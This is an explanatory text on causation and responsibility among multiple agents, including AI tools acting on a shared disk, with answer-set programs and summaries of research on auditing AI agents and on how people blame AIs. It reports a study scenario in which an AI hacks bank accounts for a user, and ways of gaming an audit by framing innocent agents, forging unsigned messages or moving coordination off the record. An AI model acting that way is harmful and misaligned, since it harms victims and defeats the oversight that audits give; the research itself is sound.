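The gap also depends on blaming an agent only if it could have guaranteed that the harm was avoided. Some philosophers ask only whether the agent failed to take the action most likely to prevent the harm. If C thinks that A and D will each write with probability 1/2, independently of each other, C's own write raises the chance of failure from 1/4 to 3/4, so C can't say that it made no difference. If that probability is 0.9, C's write raises the chance only from 0.81 to 0.99. The gap and the fishermen's problem return as the agents become sure that the others will behave badly.

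### Causing the harm and being able to prevent it

An agent may be able to prevent a loss without contributing to it, or contribute to a loss it could not have prevented. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, test for both contribution and the ability to prevent. They extend the situation calculus definition of cause to agents that act at the same moment. Within each step, they look for the smallest sets of moves that would have been enough for the outcome, then trace each set back to the earlier moves it depended on. If two agents throw stones at a bottle and either throw would have broken it, this method gives two separate causal chains rather than one joint cause.

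In their main example, two killers each put half a lethal dose into a drink, and an innocent waiter serves it. One of the killers is ready to serve it if the waiter does not. A guard could intervene but does nothing.

| | Contributed to the attempt | Could have prevented it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | yes | yes | yes |
| The waiter | yes | no | no |
| The guard | no | yes | no |

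This example proves that neither kind of responsibility implies the other. The combined test identifies the killers, which is the answer most people would want.

The test reaches that answer partly by accident. It clears the waiter because a killer was ready to serve the drink in her place, not because she knew nothing about the poison. If the killers had relied on her completely, she could have prevented the attempt by not serving, so she would fail the test too, even though she would know no more about the poison.

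Because of the same weakness, the combined test can clear an agent that deserves blame. Suppose B's index had been in the scratch folder from the start, A deleted it at three o'clock, and D was going to empty the folder at four. A caused the loss but could not have prevented it by holding back. D contributed nothing to the loss and could not have prevented it alone either. No agent meets the combined test, even if A knew what it was deleting. The test is useful for finding the agents with the strongest case against them, but an investigator should not clear the others without checking what they knew and which norms applied to them.

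## Computing the verdict and checking it

So far we have worked out every verdict by hand, which is manageable for two tools on one disk, but a real log may list thousands of actions. In answer set programming (ASP), an investigator writes down facts and rules, and a program called a solver finds every set of conclusions that satisfies them and includes only what they support. Each such set is called an answer set.

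### The shared disk as a program

This program contains the four laws of the disk, the trajectory and the norm on moving files:

```
% start, log and norm
holds(present,0).  -holds(scratch,0).  holds(usable,0).
occurs(c,tidy,0).  occurs(a,sweep,1).
breach(X,T) :- occurs(X,tidy,T), holds(present,T), X != b, not agreed(X).

% causal laws
holds(scratch,T+1)  :- occurs(X,tidy,T),  holds(present,T).
-holds(present,T+1) :- occurs(X,sweep,T), holds(scratch,T).

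% static laws
-holds(scratch,T) :- -holds(present,T).
-holds(usable,T)  :- -holds(present,T).

% inertia
holds(F,T+1)  :- holds(F,T),  not -holds(F,T+1), T < 2.
-holds(F,T+1) :- -holds(F,T), not holds(F,T+1),  T < 2.
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and the numbers are moments in time. A minus sign means something is false, while "not" means only that no rule shows it to be true. The first inertia rule therefore keeps a fluent true unless some rule makes it false.

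The solver returns one answer set. It contains the same three states that we calculated by hand, including -holds(usable,2), which means the dataset is unusable at the end. It also contains breach(c,0), because C ran tidy at time 0 and nothing shows that B agreed. If investigators find a message in which B agreed, they add the fact agreed(c), which removes the breach and leaves the states unchanged.

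For the but-for test, they delete "occurs(c,tidy,0)" and run the program again, which leaves the dataset usable at time 2.

If the program has several answer sets, the facts leave open what happened, perhaps because a tool is unpredictable. If it has none, the facts and the rules contradict each other.

### What a proof of soundness covers

Investigators can instead find causes by tracing, using the ASP version of the NESS test by Sarmiento and colleagues. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, they prove that this translation is sound and complete, meaning that the program reports all the causes under their definition and nothing else.

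The running example is a village that loses its drinking water. A loudspeaker factory and a medicine factory start production at the same moment, and their wastewater pollutes the lake. The medicine factory's waste is harmful only because its treatment plant was already broken. The root causes of the villagers' loss are the two decisions to start production and the broken treatment plant.

The proof guarantees that the program will find these causes, but not that the treatment plant was broken or that the wastewater reached the lake. If the modeller forgot the rule connecting the lake to the village, even a sound and complete program would report that the village still had water, because that follows from the rules it was given.

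The proof also doesn't show that the definition is right. The definition misses agent E when E cancels the nightly copying of B's index, so a sound and complete implementation must miss E too. For investigators, "sound and complete" means that the programmers translated the definition without mistakes, which is useful but doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

### How long the calculation takes

Applying Halpern and Pearl's definitions requires a search for the right variables to hold fixed. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern, 2014) reports how hard this is for the first two versions. The result for the modified version is Halpern's own.

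| Definition | Difficulty of deciding whether something is a cause |
|---|---|
| Original (2001), true-or-false variables | NP-complete |
| Original (2001), any variables | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Updated (2005) | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified (2015) | Dᴾ-complete |

A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes, although finding such a proof may take very long. "Complete" means as hard as any problem in the class. Under the modified definition, finding alternative values and a set of variables to hold fixed is an NP task. One must also show that no smaller part of the cause would do, a task in which a "no" answer has a quickly checkable proof. Dᴾ covers problems that combine the two. A single action has no smaller parts, so only the NP task remains, which fits the NP-complete classification in *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025). The 2005 version is harder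 because the action must be enough under every selection of the imagined changes, so even checking a proposed set requires a search.

Asking about harm instead of cause does not help. According to *Quantifying Harm* (2022), deciding whether an event harmed an agent is also Dᴾ-complete.

With 20 variables that might be held fixed, there are about a million sets to try, and with 40 there are about a trillion. If each of tidy's 40,000 moves were a variable, no computer could try every set. These are worst cases, and a search may find a cause early. *Searching for Actual Causes* therefore develops approximate algorithms, which are better for showing that an agent's action was a cause than for ruling it out. If an approximate search proposes that A's sweep was a cause and lists the variables to hold fixed, anyone can check this with one calculation. If it finds nothing against A, it may have missed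 the sets that would show A's sweep was a cause.

Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, find that deciding causes under the updated and modified definitions is easier in fault trees than in general. Fault trees are diagrams that engineers use to break down a failure into failures of components, using only "and" and "or". Their example is the fish doorbell in Utrecht, which lets people watching an underwater camera alert the operator of a lock when fish are waiting. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the operator fail to act.

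Repairing one component never makes another one fail, so holding variables at their actual values can't help to avoid the failure. Under the modified definition, a cause is therefore a minimal set of failures whose repair would have opened the lock. If everything fails at once, the electricity and the public are together a cause, and so are the electricity and the operator. A computer can check a proposed set by testing that the lock opens when every member is repaired and stays shut when any one member is left unrepaired.

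The equations for D's late sweep don't have this form, because D's sweep deletes the index only if A's did *not*. For a long log, it is best to start with tracing and the but-for test, which needs only one short rerun for each of the 40,000 moves. Investigators can then run the slow search only on the few actions for which the two methods give different results.

### Audita's record and its verdict

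*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines a secure record with this kind of analysis, for AI agents and the robots they command. Every agent must sign each message it sends, and the message must list the earlier messages the agent is acting on and state its intended effect. At regular intervals, a recorder calculates one short code from all the messages in the interval and chains it to the previous code. Anyone who later alters a message changes the code, so the other parties will notice.

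After an accident, Audita takes the messages that lead to the outcome and analyses them in three stages:

1. It removes commands whose effects never reached the outcome. This clears D, whose late sweep found an empty folder.
2. It applies the modified definition to the rest. If a cause contains |*X*| variables and requires |*W*| others to be held fixed, its grade is 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|), and each agent gets the highest grade of any cause it belongs to. When A and D sweep in the same second, each gets 1/2 and C gets 1.
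3. It reruns events without the suspected cause and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls.

The verdict lists separately which duties applied to the agent, whether it breached them, how far it was involved in causing the outcome, and what the harm was. An agent is culpable only if it breached a duty and its involvement is above zero.

This separation mostly improves on naming one culprit, but the rule makes A culpable for emptying the folder without first listing its contents, even if listing them would have changed nothing. Du and Chen describe causation as whether the *violation* mattered, but their grade covers everything the agent did. Rerunning events with A's action replaced by a compliant one would fix this.

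### Can anyone game the verdict?

Du and Chen prove that Audita never finds an agent culpable if its own signed conduct complied with its duties, whatever the other agents do. This is narrower than their claim to have proved that nobody can game the verdict. An insider can easily fake the *involvement* of a compliant agent C by following the policy "if C has sent its usual message, do the damage; otherwise behave", which turns C's innocent message into a but-for cause. In 600 simulated incidents, such attacks always raised the victim's involvement to the maximum but never made it culpable. Audita also named the attacker each time.

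Deleting evidence doesn't produce a false acquittal either, because Audita reports each grade as a range that covers everything the missing messages might have contained. A deletion widens that range and leaves a visible gap.

Audita's guarantees assume that nobody steals a signing key, that investigators can rerun the system exactly, and that agents influence each other only through recorded messages. Investigators usually can't exactly rerun agents that use a commercial language model over the internet, and in those cases Audita offers only statistical evidence.

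The shared disk violates the assumption about messages. C never sent A anything, but it affected A's sweep by changing what was in the folder. A had no reason to list C's run of tidy among the messages it was acting on, so Audita might leave C out of the analysis altogether. The problem would probably go away if the file system signed a message for every change and each deletion referred to the move that put the file there. When the researchers deliberately moved 31% of the coordination off the record, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, though no agent got too much blame.

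The guarantees also assume a given set of duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. Helping to write the duties would be a more effective way to influence Audita's verdicts than forging messages.

They also prove that an auditor that sees only the record cannot, by judging conduct alone, clear every compliant agent and also catch every harmful mistake. This is because an agent may follow every rule, reason consistently and still make an honest mistake that causes harm.

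### How Audita performed

In the first experiment, Du and Chen had a team of language models, made up of a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier, solve school mathematics problems. They introduced faults and compared each method's verdicts with the correct degrees of responsibility. The second experiment used simulated robot accidents based on the structures of accidents in 42 public reports. The table gives the error, the total difference between the reported and correct degrees.

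| Method | Mathematics team | Robot accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, reading the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

A version of Audita without access to the correct answers to the mathematics problems did slightly better, at 0.159. In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, so any method that blames only one agent would be wrong in those cases.

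These comparisons favour Audita because the correct degrees came from the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses, so a Shapley value that ignores duties could not match them. Audita's error of zero shows that the program calculates what it is supposed to, much as a soundness proof does.

The test on 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault is more convincing. Audita blamed no one, while the language-model judges named somebody in every run, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. The judges ran on Qwen2.5, an old family of models, and newer ones may do better.

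Forged messages did not change the verdict on the signed record, but on an unsigned copy they caused an innocent agent to be blamed in all 450 attempts.

Audita's advantage disappears when investigators can't rerun events. On 184 existing logs from other systems, a reduced version picked the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for the judges. Audita's computing time also doubles with each extra candidate, reaching about a second at eight. If the doubling continued, 20 candidates would take over an hour and 30 would take about seven weeks. Nobody has yet tried Audita on physical robots, and it doesn't cover harm that builds up gradually without crossing a threshold.

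### An early comparison with people

Before most of this work, Mao and Gratch built a program to predict whom people would blame (*Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions*, 2012). The program starts with whoever directly produced the outcome. If somebody coerced that agent, it moves up the chain of command until it reaches an agent that nobody coerced. It then sets the degree of responsibility by what that agent intended and could foresee. It infers coercion and intention partly from conversation. In a military training exercise, for example, a lieutenant orders a sergeant to split his forces, the sergeant objects, and the lieutenant repeats the order, so the program holds the lieutenant responsible.

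Forty-eight students and staff at one university judged what the characters knew and intended in stories about a company chairman whose vice president starts a project that harms the environment. The program's conclusions agreed with the participants' judgments at a kappa of 0.732, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

In a second experiment, 27 people judged four versions of the firing squad with one live bullet. In the plain version, 19 blamed all the marksmen, which fits Chockler and Halpern's measure. When a commander ordered the shooting, most people blamed only the commander. Mao and Gratch's program matched the majority in three versions and partly in the fourth, where the marksmen chose their own bullets and opinion was split. Mao and Gratch counted Chockler and Halpern's measure as matching only the plain version.

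That score is somewhat unfair. With a commander, the measure gives him a degree of 1 and each marksman 1/10. This is close to blaming only the commander, but it was counted as a mismatch because the marksmen's degrees were not zero. The experiment does correctly show that the measure ignores coercion, so a marksman who objected to the order gets the same blame as one who was eager to shoot.

### How people judge an AI and its user

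Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about an AI system that makes money for a user by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses. In the first of five studies, with 50 participants, the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack. The AI scored 80.4 and the user 42.2.

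The second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided for itself. The effect size is the average difference between each participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

| Who decided what | User | AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | 0.52 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 | 0.69 |
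| AI chose both | 48.0 | 78.1 | 0.58 |

Choosing the means mattered a great deal, but choosing the goal as well made no significant difference.

The third study, with 160 people, swapped the roles. When an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack, the human scored 92.7, compared with 79.5 for an AI that had made the same choice.

The fourth study added a developer, who had either ignored the results of a safety test or not run one. Participants judged the developer to be a major cause in both cases. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings, especially when the user had asked only for money, but hardly changed the AI's. The fifth study instead described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. Participants rated the tool higher than the language model, and the rating of the user who had asked only for money fell from 50.9 to 25.0.

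Average blame ratings for an AI can also hide a disagreement about whether it makes sense to blame machines. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha's *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found, in three studies with 1,153 participants, that people blamed designers and users more when a decision seemed unfair or harmful, but this had little effect on how much they blamed the AI. Participants blamed the AI about as much as the humans if they thought machines could deserve blame, and the others chose not to blame it.

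### When people disagree with a definition

Whether such disagreement counts against a definition depends partly on the definition's purpose. Mao and Gratch distinguish models of how people assign blame from models of how they ought to. A descriptive model fails if people disagree with it, but disagreement alone can't refute a definition meant to improve their judgments.

The fall from 50.9 to 25.0 is a case where the formal definitions are right to disagree with people. The user made the same request, and the loss depended on it, whether the AI had one part or two. A firm could use this effect to shift attention from its users by drawing a more detailed diagram of its software.

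People also seem to judge causes by different criteria from those in the definitions. When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, yet they rated the user as much more of a cause. They were probably taking into account the user's wrongdoing and control, which an investigator would judge at a later step.

However, definitions can't ignore people's judgments altogether. Halpern and Pearl revised theirs because it implied that a man who loaded a gun that nobody fired was to blame. The only evidence against that verdict was that almost everyone finds it absurd. Carro and Lagnado also note that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so a court may reject a verdict that most people can't accept.

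A reasonable test is to tell people the facts and the norms, ask about cause and breach separately, and see whether the disagreement remains. A definition that makes D's sweep of an empty folder part of the cause has a problem if most people still think the sweep did nothing, but not if they change their minds once they learn that B had agreed to the move.

Language models are a poor substitute for this test. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models with human judgments on 7,639 questions and found only partial agreement, though larger models agreed more. Even the two psychologists who supplied the human judgments disagreed on about one question in eight, and the researchers left those questions out.

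### Which verdicts survive

Before anyone acts on a verdict, investigators should change each doubtful part of the model and see what happens. The solver can do some of this by itself. They number the four laws, add a condition to each so that it applies only if it has not been dropped, and add these lines:

```
law(1..4).
{ dropped(L) : law(L) } 1.
{ agreed(c) }.
:- holds(usable,2).
```

The second line lets the solver drop at most one law, and the third lets it assume either that B agreed to the move or that B did not, which gives ten combinations. The last line rejects every combination in which the dataset still works at the end, because that would contradict B's complaint. This removes the six combinations that drop tidy's law, sweep's law, or the law that the dataset needs its index. In the remaining four, the loss depends on both C's and A's actions, but C is in breach only in the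 two where B did not agree to the move.

The complaint can't reveal every mistake, so each kind of error needs its own check:

| Mistake | Effect on the verdict | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| No variable for which sweep deleted the index | If D sweeps after A, both sweeps become part of one cause | Reversing the order of the sweeps changes nothing |
| A law is missing | B appears to have lost nothing | B's complaint contradicts the model |
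| Sweep's law lacks its condition | C is no longer a cause | On a test disk, sweep leaves the index alone |
| A norm or a permission is wrong | C's breach appears or disappears, and the causes stay the same | The parties' messages and agreements contradict it |
| A probability is too low | C no longer seems careless | Nothing in the log contradicts it |

Probabilities need the most caution, so investigators can test a range of values. Suppose they know only that a sensible agent would have assigned a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 to tidy moving the index. The earlier threshold for a dry run, 0.125, lies inside that range, so they can't tell whether C was careless. If the dataset were worth ten times as much, C would have been careless at every probability in the range.

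Once investigators of the original dispute have tested sweep on another disk, they could therefore report without reservation that C's run of tidy and A's sweep together caused the loss. They should report that C broke the norm on moving unless B had agreed, and that C was careless if it should have seen at least a one-in-eight chance that tidy would move the index.
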